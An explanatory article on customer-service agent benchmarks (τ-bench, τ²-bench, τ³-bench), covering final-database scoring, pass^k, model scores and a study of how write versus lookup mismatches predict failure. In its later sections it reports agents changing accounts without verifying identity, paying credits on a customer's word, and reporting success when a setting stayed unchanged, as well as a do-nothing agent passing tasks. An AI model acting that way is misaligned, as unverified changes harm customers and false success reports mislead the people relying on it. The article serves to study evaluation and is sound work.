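# Where tool-using AI agents fail in customer service: changing the database versus looking things up

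## How a customer-service benchmark with a simulated database works

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only writes text, an agent can also send requests to other software and act on the answers. In customer service, it can find out what a customer wants, look up the account or order, and change the company's records where necessary, for instance by entering a refund. Researchers test such agents in a simulation with invented customers and an invented company, so nobody loses money if the agent cancels the wrong order. The researchers also know in advance how the records should look at the end, so a program can grade the result.

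Some of an agent's requests only look up information, while others change the records. A needless lookup takes a moment, but a refund for the wrong item stays in the records until somebody notices, so it matters whether agents go wrong more often on changes than on lookups. A plain success rate doesn't show this because of how these tests count success.

Many of these benchmarks are modeled on τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for Tool-Agent-User), which Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, first released in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) has 115 tasks for an imaginary online shop and 50 for an imaginary airline. In each task, one customer has one errand, which may have several parts.

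### Who sees what

Each business has a database. The shop's holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot open either database directly. Instead, it uses a set of tools, which are small Python functions, each with a name and some parameters. To use a tool, the agent makes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. An argument value is what the agent enters for one parameter, such as the order number in a return request. Each call returns data or an error message.

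The agent also has the policy, a document of rules on what it may do and under which conditions. The tools' code enforces some of these rules. If the agent names a payment method not in the customer's profile, the call fails with the message "Error: payment not found". Other rules exist only in the document. An airline passenger's baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues compare this to a human employee's freedom.

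A second language model, GPT-4 in the original benchmark, plays the customer. This simulated user follows a hidden instruction, a few sentences long, that gives it a name, a request and some preferences. It sees the messages it exchanges with the agent but not the policy or the tool calls, so its only information about the state of its order is what the agent tells it. When the request has been dealt with, the simulated user sends a stop marker and the episode ends. An episode is one conversation with its tool calls, from the first message to the score.

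For each task, the benchmark includes an answer key listing the database changes that make up the correct solution. These changes are called reference actions, or gold actions in some papers. Only the scoring program reads the key, so neither of the two models has access to it.

The paper models a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on a world it can see only in part. The state of that world consists of the database and the user. The same call on the same database always has the same effect, but the simulated user can reply differently to the same message because its language model picks words partly at random. All the variation between two attempts at one task therefore comes from the language models behind the agent and the user.

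### Lookups and changes

A read call, or lookup, returns information and leaves the database as it was. A write call, or write, changes it. The names of the tools mostly give away which is which:

| | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | `find_user_id_by_email`, `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, `get_user_details`, `get_order_details`, `get_product_details`, `list_all_product_types` | `return_delivered_order_items`, `exchange_delivered_order_items`, and others that cancel or modify a pending order or change an address |
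| Airline | `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details`, `search_direct_flight`, `search_onestop_flight`, `list_all_airports` | `book_reservation`, `cancel_reservation`, `update_reservation_flights`, and others for further changes and refunds |

Yao and colleagues count 7 write tools and 8 others in the shop, and 6 write tools and 7 others at the airline. Two of the others in each business, a calculator and a transfer to a human employee, neither fetch nor alter a record. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of how similarly different models use tools, has a third class called generic. Its lists of read tools, shown in the table, contain only the remaining six for the shop and five for the airline.

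The counts changed slightly in τ²-bench, the successor from the same company. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives 7 writes and 6 reads for the shop and 6 of each for the airline. *Gecko* (2026) gives the same numbers and describes a simulator that gives an agent feedback on its calls so that the agent can improve them. Lookups run on the benchmark's real database, since they cannot damage it, while changes run only in the simulator.

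A lookup often supplies the fact that decides whether a change is allowed. In an airline example from the τ-bench paper, a customer wants to fly to a different city on the same day. The agent reads reservation JK9O19 and finds a basic economy ticket created at 6 p.m. on 14 May. The policy forbids modifying basic economy tickets, or cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The simulated time is 3 p.m. on 15 May, 21 hours after booking. The agent declines the change, offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and calls `cancel_reservation` after the customer accepts a cancellation. Four hours later, the same call would have broken the policy, and the agent could not have known this from the customer's messages alone.

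### One return, step by step

In the shop task that Yao and colleagues print in full, the customer is Mei Davis, who lives in zip code 80217. Her hidden instruction is to return a water bottle, exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each, and mention both requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad today, and very brief.

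The policy makes this task difficult because a delivered order can go through a return or an exchange only once, and all of Mei's items are in the same order. The agent has to find out that she must choose, work out both amounts and tell her.

The customer's opening request contains neither an account number nor an order number. The agent asks who she is and calls `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with her first name, last name and zip code, which returns the user ID `mei_davis_8935`. It then calls `get_user_details` with that ID to get her profile, including her payment methods and orders. The agent may still have to search for the right order. In a dialogue from *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), the same customer writes in about a broken office chair. The agent tells her that it cannot safely select the item without an order number, then finds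 the chair by looking through her orders.

The agent calls `get_order_details` for order #W2890441 and finds that its status is "delivered" and that it contains a water bottle (item 2366567022), a pet bed (item 2751999929), an office chair (item 8069050545) and a skateboard. Returning the bottle would refund its price of $54.04. For the exchange, the agent needs the prices of the other versions, so it calls `get_product_details` once for pet beds and once for office chairs, picks the cheapest of each and adds up the price differences. The exchange would save $41.64, which is $12.40 less than the return.

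So far the agent has only read. It now tells Mei that she can have one or the other, gives her both figures, and, when she picks the return, asks her to confirm it, because the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return goes through. After her yes comes the only write in the whole episode, a call to `return_delivered_order_items` with three arguments:

- `order_id`: "#W2890441"
- `item_ids`: a list with one entry, "2366567022"
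- `payment_method_id`: "credit_card_1061405"

The order's status changes to "return requested", the agent reports back, and the simulated user ends the conversation.

Agents do not always handle the task this way. In a run of the same task from *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the agent promised Mei both the return and the exchange. The return went through, but the exchange failed with an error, probably because under the policy a return changes the order's status from "delivered" and an exchange requires that status. Mei still got the return she would have chosen. The scoring rule determines whether such a run counts as a success.

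### Scoring by the final database

τ-bench marks an episode by its result. The score, or reward, is the product of two parts, each of them 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first part, $r_{\text{action}}$, is 1 if the database at the end of the episode is identical to the one the reference actions produce. This is final-state scoring. The second part, $r_{\text{output}}$, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every piece of information the task requires. For Mei Davis, those are the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise, each part is 0, and a zero in either part makes the whole score zero.

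The scoring program can work out the expected database without a stored copy. *SpeechGym* (2026) describes a training environment for voice agents that uses τ²-bench's scoring program unchanged. According to the paper, the program starts a fresh copy of the environment, runs the reference actions on it, and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left behind. Because it compares only the two end states, most of the conversation can vary without affecting the score. Mei can open with her name or with the bottle, and the agent can ask its questions in one message or in five. The agent can also look up the skateboard, fetch the order three times or first search for the customer under a wrong zip code, because lookups don't change the database. A bad lookup can still do harm indirectly if the agent copies a wrong value from it into a write, but the scoring program detects only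 the wrong write.

A write, by contrast, must match the reference exactly. Suppose the agent does everything else right but enters item 8069050545 in the return instead of 2366567022. The number it entered is for the office chair in the same order, so the database records a return for the chair, while the reference database has one for the bottle. Because of this one wrong entry, $r_{\text{action}}$ is 0 and the episode fails, with no partial credit for the correct lookups, order number and savings calculation. The episode would also fail if the agent sent the refund to another of Mei's payment methods.

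The agent also cannot repair the mistake, because a delivered order can go through a return or an exchange only once. Some benchmarks have no operation that restores an earlier state, including the one in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), which also compares the final database with a replayed reference. In τ-bench, the once-only rules cover only orders, so an agent that enters a wrong address in a customer's profile could presumably overwrite it and still finish with the right database. An impossible value is often harmless too. If the agent enters a payment method that Mei does not have, the tool returns an error and leaves the database unchanged, and the agent can try again. A mistake is more serious when the wrong value is valid for the tool, because the tool then changes the database.

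A comparison of end states also lets some bad episodes through. If the agent returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, it has broken the policy, but the database looks the same as after a confirmed return. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary for a good episode but not sufficient. The check on the messages has the reverse problem of failing some acceptable episodes. If the agent tells Mei she would save "about 42 dollars" on the exchange, it has told her roughly what she wanted to know, but the episode fails because the string "41.64" is missing. Even if the agent that promised her both things at once had sent the refund to the right card and ended with the correct database, it could still have failed because it never had a reason to mention the second sum.

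Final-state scoring works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, and much of the work of building the benchmark went into ensuring this. Without the sentence about saving the most money, the simulated Mei might choose the return in one attempt and the exchange in the next, and the scoring program would mark one of two equally good outcomes as wrong. A missing preference for a payment method would cause the same problem. To find such gaps, the τ-bench team wrote a first version of each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, tightened the wording and repeated this until they saw no more ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and rechecked all those the agent rarely or never solved, but some errors in the reference actions remained.

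τ²-bench keeps both of the original checks and adds three optional ones, which test whether particular conditions hold in the final state, whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true (for example, that the agent confirmed a refund), and whether particular calls occurred. Each task uses some subset of the five checks, and the score is still their product, so failing one check fails the whole episode. The added checks matter most in a new telephone-support domain, where the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark that the UK government's AI testers maintain and last updated in June 2026, includes a fourth domain, banking. The score for most banking tasks again depends on comparing the final database with the result of replaying the required actions.

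### Repeated attempts and pass^k

A company that handles the same kind of return thousands of times a week cares more about whether the agent gets it right every time than whether it succeeds in a single episode. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks.

To estimate it, one runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes c. The estimate is

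$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k attempts that consist entirely of successes.

Suppose an agent attempts Mei's return 8 times and succeeds 6 times, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose 4 of the 8 attempts, and 15 ways to choose 4 of the 6 successes, so the estimate for this task is 15/70, or about 0.21. This formula, which uses binomial coefficients, is unbiased. Raising the success rate to the fourth power instead gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, and with few attempts that shortcut is too high on average.

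A second task, which the agent solves in all 8 attempts, contributes 1, and a third, which it solves in 3, contributes 0, since 3 successes cannot fill a group of 4. Averaged over the three tasks, pass^4 is about 0.40, while the ordinary success rate, which equals pass^1, is 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Programming benchmarks often use a similarly named measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On these same 24 attempts, pass@4 is 0.98. That measure makes sense when a programmer can run tests and keep a version that works, but if an agent returns a customer's chair by mistake, the customer gets no benefit from three other attempts in which it would not have.

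How fast pass^k falls as k grows depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never the other half has a pass^k of 0.5 for every k. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has the same overall success rate, but its pass^8 is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count pass^k among the measures of consistency and propose another that separates consistency from skill. For a task with success rate p, their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. The first agent scores 1 on this measure and the second scores 0. An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1, though its pass^k is 0.

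In the Mei Davis task, all eight attempts counted by pass^8 have the same customer, order and hidden instruction, and only the wording of the conversation changes. In its announcement of *τ-Bench*, Sierra explains pass^8 more broadly, as the chance that the agent resolves eight cases of the same issue with different customers. With real customers, the accounts and orders would differ too.

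## Scores on τ-bench and its successors, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested on τ-bench in 2024. On a single attempt, it solved 61.2% of the online retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. The older GPT-3.5 solved 20.0% and 10.8%, and Meta's Llama 3 70B solved between 14% and 15% of each.

GPT-4o's retail score dropped below 25% when all eight attempts at a task had to succeed. If it had had the same 61.2% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. So it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and failed often on others.

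### How GPT-4o failed

Yao and colleagues read one GPT-4o attempt at each of the 115 retail tasks to find out what went wrong. GPT-4o failed 40 of them. Four of those failures came from a typo or an ambiguity in the simulated customer's instruction, and the other 36 were the agent's fault.

In 55% of these failures, the agent entered a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information. GPT-4o usually chose the right tool in such cases but filled in one or more arguments incorrectly. In one episode, a customer wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB. Only one lamp in the shop fits, and the agent picks a different one. Wrong information includes miscalculating a total price or not providing a tracking number the customer asked for.

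Another 25% were wrong decisions, in which the agent misunderstood the shop's rules and made the wrong type of call. One customer wants to exchange "a couple of items". The policy requires the agent to collect all the items before the order's single exchange, but the agent exchanges one item straight away and then can't exchange the other. In the remaining 19%, the agent finished only part of the request. For example, a customer asks for the wrong address to be fixed in all of their orders, and the agent stops after checking one.

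These shares are rough because they come from only 36 failures, split into about 20, 9 and 7 episodes. They also don't separate lookups from writes. In the lamp episode, the agent made a bad write because it compared the lamps incorrectly. In the address episode, it missed some writes because it never looked at the other orders. Yao and colleagues also found that retail tasks with more writes in the answer key are harder, but such tasks tend to contain more requests and need more lookups too, so this doesn't show that the writes make them harder.

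A separate experiment removed the policy document to test how much the agent used it. GPT-4o's score on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellations are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on airline tasks, presumably because it couldn't apply those rules even with the document.

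A year later, Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures by cause in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*. They used GPT-4o for both the agent and the customer, ran up to five attempts at every retail and airline task, and read the conversations by hand. They describe four causes:

- The simulated customer drifts away from its instruction, typically late in a long conversation.
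- The agent loses track of the request and leaves out an item, picks the wrong one or applies the change to the wrong order.
- The agent breaks a rule of the policy, as when it tried to exchange Mei Davis's chair and pet bed after her return had already gone through.
- The agent misreads what the customer means. A customer who asks to "return" an item and get a different one wants an exchange, but the agent may enter a plain return.

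Mishra and colleagues think the first three happen largely because models follow instructions less well as the conversation gets longer. Their system, IRMA, tries to correct this by giving the agent the customer's earlier messages again, along with a short list of the relevant rules and a few suggested tools, before it acts. On single attempts, IRMA made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which averaged 51.8% over both domains, against 51.4% with ordinary tool calling. Mishra and colleagues report a larger gain in consistency, with a 12.7% advantage on pass^5, which requires all five attempts to succeed.

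### τ²-bench: customers who have to do something themselves

In retail and airline tasks, the simulated customer can only talk to the agent. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, the customer also has 15 write tools and 15 read tools for operating a simulated phone. The agent has 6 write tools and 7 read tools for the company's records. It can enable roaming on a line, but it can't operate the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the status bar or change a setting, then work from what the customer reports.

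Barres and colleagues built the tasks out of small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it (such as turning on airplane mode), one or more calls that repair it, and a check on the result (such as whether the phone has service). Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 possible tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. A task counts as solved if all its checks pass at the end, so the telecom score does not depend on comparing the whole database with a reference.

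GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks. In telecom, OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, reached 42%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 49%. Claude's single-attempt scores in airline and telecom were about equal, but its telecom score fell faster when several attempts in a row had to succeed.

The low scores might arise because the agent can't work out what is wrong with the phone, or because it knows but fails to get the customer to fix it. Barres and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using two modes. In No-User mode, there is no customer, and the agent gets a ticket that describes the problem and controls all the tools itself, including those on the phone. In Oracle Plan mode, the agent works with a customer but receives the complete list of correct calls for both sides, so it only has to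 get them carried out.

Moving from No-User mode to the normal setup cost GPT-4.1 18 percentage points and o4-mini 25. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of guiding a customer. I would expect some of the gap to have a duller cause, 

because the ticket also states the criteria for success, which a customer's complaint does not. GPT-4.1's numbers also imply that it solved only about half of the tasks with no customer to guide, so coordination cannot be the whole problem.

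Giving the agent the correct plan raised both models' scores, o4-mini's more than GPT-4.1's. Longer tasks had lower success rates in every setup. With the customer present, success fell nearly to zero on tasks that need more than seven actions. In No-User mode, where the agent works alone, scores were 30 to 40 points higher on short tasks but less than 20 points higher on long ones, because the agent also failed at those alone.

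### τ³-bench: bank documents and phone calls

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. It corrects many of the older tasks and adds voice conversations and a banking domain.

In the older domains, the agent has the whole policy and the full list of tools from the start, but in banking it has to find them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 698 documents on accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures, about 195,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent can't call one until it has found the tool's name there. An average task needs information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33.

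One customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The agent can only learn that it must cancel the card instead by reading the card's rules and transaction history. If it freezes the card as asked, it makes the wrong change to the database.

Among agents that had to search for the documents themselves, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 25.5%, using ordinary command-line tools. The best pass^4 was 13.4%, from the same model with a different search method. To see how much of the failure came from searching, Shi and colleagues also gave each agent exactly the documents its task required. Claude Opus 4.5 then did best, with 39.7% on single attempts and 26.8% on pass^4. Average success across the six model configurations rose from 19.2% with command-line search to 32.2% with the right documents supplied. Finding the documents is therefore a real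 obstacle, but the agents still failed about two thirds of the tasks when they were given every document they needed.

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed episodes and grouped the explanations. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unfounded assumptions, such as assuming that a question about referral bonuses was only about credit cards. In about 14.5%, the agent mishandled the way products affect each other, for instance by choosing a savings account for its promotional bonus when another account paid more without one. Two smaller groups relate more directly to changing the database. In about 5%, the agent carried out requests in the wrong order. The order matters because, for example, the bank automatically rejects a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending. In about 4%, the agent believed the customer without checking. For example, a customer says that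 all their disputes have been approved, and the agent pays out the credits although the system has just reported that one is still under review. These four groups cover less than half of the failures.

In the voice part of the benchmark, the agent listens and speaks at the same time, and the simulated caller may have an accent, interrupt, or call from a noisy café over a bad line. According to Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench, text models that reason before answering solved about 85% of the tasks, and non-reasoning text models solved about 54%. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Their failures often start with a lookup. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it cannot find the customer's account, and every later step fails. Victor Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed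 most of the gap to non-reasoning text models in about eight months.

### The newest scores

Telecom was once the hardest domain, but the top models now solve nearly all of its tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself, and its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists both JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%. In June 2026, the company replaced telecom with banking in its overall index of model intelligence because the newer banking tasks separate the leading models better.

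Retail scores are also close to the ceiling. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Retail* lists a developer-reported score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first at 91.9%. That page labels the benchmark τ-bench, but the 91.9% may be from the τ²-bench version of the tasks.

Airline scores are lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 70.0% on the original tasks, according to LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*. On 29 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* with 79.9%. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers, runs the test mainly to compare those providers. Faulty answer keys also lower airline scores, so agent errors don't account for all of the remaining 20%.

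Banking is the only domain where agents still have a lot of room to improve. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The top score is twice the best from March, although some of the rise may come from the corrected tasks and grader that Artificial Analysis adopted in August.

| Domain | Benchmark release | Model | Single-attempt success | Source |
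|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | τ-bench | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Retail | τ-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | LLM Stats |
| Retail | τ-bench or τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | AnotherWrapper |
| Airline | τ-bench | GPT-4o | 35.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline | τ-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | LLM Stats |
| Airline | τ²-bench | Claude Fable 5 | 79.9% | OpenRouter |
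| Telecom | τ²-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues |
| Telecom | τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | LLM Stats |
| Banking | τ³-bench | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| Banking | τ³-bench | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The rows come from different testers with different simulated customers and settings, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little.

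### Has consistency kept up?

An agent with a success rate near 100% must also have a high pass^8. For a given success rate, pass^8 is lowest when the failures are spread evenly over all tasks, and even then an agent that solves 99.1% of its telecom attempts has a pass^8 of about 93%. The possible range is much wider at lower success rates. An agent that solves 91.9% of retail attempts could have a pass^8 anywhere from about 51%, if its failures are spread evenly, to 91.9%, if they always fall on the same tasks.

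The evidence is less encouraging for scores in the middle range. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose a good deal. Their reliability score covers repeated attempts, but also how well an agent copes with disturbances such as failing tools and whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

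Princeton's public leaderboard, HAL, shows the repeated attempts separately. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers 13 agents on the 26 airline tasks that remain after the removal of faulty ones. Accuracy runs from 32.1% to 83.1%. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.69 and the most accurate has 0.77, which is a small difference for a gap of 51 points. Since this measure also rewards an agent for failing every time, it is more useful in combination with accuracy. If p is an agent's success rate on a task and C is its outcome consistency, then averaging over tasks gives

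$$\text{average of } p^2 = \text{accuracy} - \frac{1 - C}{4}$$

The left side is roughly the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed. One agent on the list has an accuracy of 65.4% and a consistency of 0.31, which gives about 48%. Another has an accuracy of 59.2% but a consistency of 0.65, which gives about 50%. The less accurate agent is therefore slightly more likely to get the same task right twice.

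HAL also measures how similar an agent's mix of tool calls is from one attempt to the next. All 13 agents score between 0.82 and 0.89, where 1 means an identical mix, even those whose results vary a lot. An agent can evidently call much the same tools in two attempts and succeed in only one. This fits the 2024 finding that GPT-4o usually picked the right tool and entered the wrong value, but a single extra or missing write would also barely change the mix.

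## Extra or missing database changes as predictors of failure

One extra or missing write barely changes an agent's mix of tool calls, but it can decide whether the episode succeeds. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) compared episodes from τ-bench's retail and airline tasks with successful solutions of the same tasks, and tested how well differences in the number of writes and lookups predicted failure.

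### Counting the differences

The study sorts an agent's actions into "mutating" ones, which are writes, and "non-mutating" ones, which are all the rest. Most of the rest are lookups, but the calculator belongs there too. If an episode has M writes and N other actions, and the reference solution has M* and N*, the two distances are

$$d_{\text{write}} = |M - M^*| \qquad d_{\text{read}} = |N - N^*|$$

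Mei Davis's task requires one write, the return of her water bottle. An agent that returns the bottle and then tries to exchange her chair has made two writes, so its write distance is 1. An agent that never enters the return also has a write distance of 1, because missing and extra calls count equally in the absolute difference. Read distance is calculated the same way, so if the reference has five lookups and the agent makes eight, the read distance is 3.

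Cuadron and colleagues started from a stricter idea, the "decisive deviation", which is the first step at which a failed episode departs from a successful one. They hypothesize that an extra write at that step is much more likely than an extra lookup to turn success into failure. But an episode can depart from the reference with a needless lookup at its second step and not go wrong until its tenth. Counting calls over the whole episode avoids having to find the step that caused the failure, but it also leaves that step unidentified.

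### The regression

Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on one or more measured quantities. It works with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With p as the probability that an episode succeeds, the model here is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{\text{write}} + \beta_2 d_{\text{read}}$$

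The constant β₀ sets the odds for an episode that matches the reference in both counts. The odds ratio for writes, exp(β₁), is the factor that multiplies the odds for each additional write mismatch when the read distance stays the same. The corresponding ratio for reads is exp(β₂). A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 0.5 means each mismatch halves the odds.

The team fitted this statistical model separately for three 2025 AI models in each domain. The last two columns below convert the ratios into success rates for an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time.

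| Domain | Model | Episodes | Odds ratio, write mismatch | Odds ratio, read mismatch | 80% after one write mismatch | 80% after one read mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 690 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 58% | 80% |
| Retail | Qwen3-Thinking | 345 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 64% | 80% |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4 | 690 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 24% | 78% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 297 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 34% | 79% |
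| Airline | Qwen3-Thinking | 297 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 26% | 78% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 297 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 14% | 76% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, one write mismatch multiplies the odds of success by 0.04, while one read mismatch multiplies them by 0.81. Starting from an 80% success rate (odds of 4), one write mismatch lowers the rate to about 14% (odds of 0.16), and one read mismatch lowers it to about 76% (odds of 3.24).

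All six write ratios are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The read ratios are significant for Claude in both domains and for Qwen3 in airline, but not in the other three rows. These p-values may be too low, because the 690 retail episodes amount to six attempts at each of the 115 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. This probably doesn't matter for the write effects, which are very large, but the weaker read effects are less certain.

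The text of *SABER* does not always match its table. In the table, a write mismatch cuts the odds of success by 55% to 92% in retail and by 87% to 96% in airline. The abstract and introduction swap the two domains, and the error remains in the abstract of the workshop version (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The introduction also gives the effect of a read mismatch as below 10% in every case, but the table includes reductions of 11% and 19%. The table is the better guide because its coefficients and odds ratios are consistent with each other.

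Comparing mismatches per call also slightly understates the harm from lookups. Writes make up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so an episode has about five other steps for every write, and the number of lookups can vary more. Five read mismatches multiply Claude's odds of success in airline by 0.81⁵, or about 0.35, which is the same effect that a single write mismatch has on GPT-5's odds in retail.

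### How much follows from the scoring rule

τ-bench scores the final database, so a single needless refund fails an episode, but needless lookups alone can't. A regression on such scores would show a strong effect for writes and a weak one for reads, even if the needless lookups caused other harm, such as exposing another customer's records.

The scoring rule is just as lenient about missing lookups. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that ends every conversation without doing anything. It passes the 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% of its retail tasks that require no write and no particular information in the messages. Its airline score is slightly higher than the 35.2% that GPT-4o reached in 2024. In one of the tasks the do-nothing agent passes, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look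 up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable, but an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state. In tasks like this, an agent can skip every lookup in the reference and still pass as long as its write distance is zero.

Actual language models can also pass tasks without matching the reference lookups. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares τ²-bench's final scores with a stricter check on whether the agent made the reference calls. The small tool-use models xLAM-2-8b and Hammer-2.1-7B each had 16 airline episodes that passed the benchmark but failed the strict check. In all of these episodes, the reference calls were only lookups. The models made a different number of lookups, entered different arguments or used a different order, none of which changed the database.

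*Willful Disobedience* (2026) used a program to check conversations against the agent's instructions. The program found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet episodes with a perfect τ²-bench reward. Many such violations are minor, like writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The program also found seven cases in which o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity. This is more serious, but a check of the final database state can't detect it if the changes themselves are correct.

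The regression also attributes to writes some of the harm caused by skipped lookups. In GPT-4o's address episode from 2024, for example, skipped lookups led to missing writes. The odds ratio for reads leaves out this indirect effect because it measures the effect of a larger read distance when the write distance stays the same.

Another reason to expect weak read effects is that a task usually has one correct set of database changes but several sensible ways to gather the information. For example, Cuadron and colleagues print a corrected airline solution that consists of a single baggage update, so an agent that reads the reservation first has a read distance of 1. If the regression used references like this one, part of the read distance is noise, and noise in a predictor pushes its odds ratio toward 1.

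Still, the scoring rule doesn't determine every result in the table. Needless lookups could have lowered the success rate indirectly, by filling the conversation with irrelevant data or using up the limited number of turns. There is little sign of this for GPT-5, whose read ratios are 0.99 and 0.96. The rule also reflects a real difference in harm, since a wrong refund usually hurts a customer more than a needless lookup does.

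### Right number of writes, wrong content

Some episodes with the wrong number of writes must have succeeded, because the write ratios go up to 0.45 and would be close to zero if every mismatch caused failure. One likely reason is that the formula as written counts write calls that fail with an error and leave the database unchanged. Valid solutions can also differ in length. For one airline task, Cuadron and colleagues accept both a single flight change and a sequence of two changes that ends with the same flight.

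The reverse problem, a failed episode with a write distance of zero, is more serious for the study. This happens if Mei's agent returns the office chair instead of the water bottle. Wrong arguments like this one were in the largest group of GPT-4o failures in the review by Yao and colleagues.

Such failures lower the success rate at a write distance of zero, which makes the step from zero to one look less harmful. This may partly explain why each model's write ratio is milder in retail than in airline. Another possible reason is that so many airline tasks require no write, so nearly any completed write causes the task to fail.

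*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026), a benchmark for office work, gives an idea of how many write errors a simple count could miss. The best system tested, which combines the model Kimi K3 with the agent program DeepAgents, failed 101 of 420 tasks. Of the database failures in those tasks, 60% involved the wrong record or a wrong value, 28% were missing writes and 11% were redundant writes. Unlike a missing or redundant write, a wrong value usually doesn't change the count. If customer-service agents fail in similar proportions, SABER's write distance misses more than half of their write errors.

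Liu and colleagues describe two failures by the same model in a different agent program, and both show how little can be learned from a count. In one, an employee back from leave asks the agent to turn off an email auto-reply. The agent finds the right account and calls the right tool, and every count is correct, but it enters the text "False" instead of the logical value False. Software that tests the setting treats any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stays on while the agent reports success.

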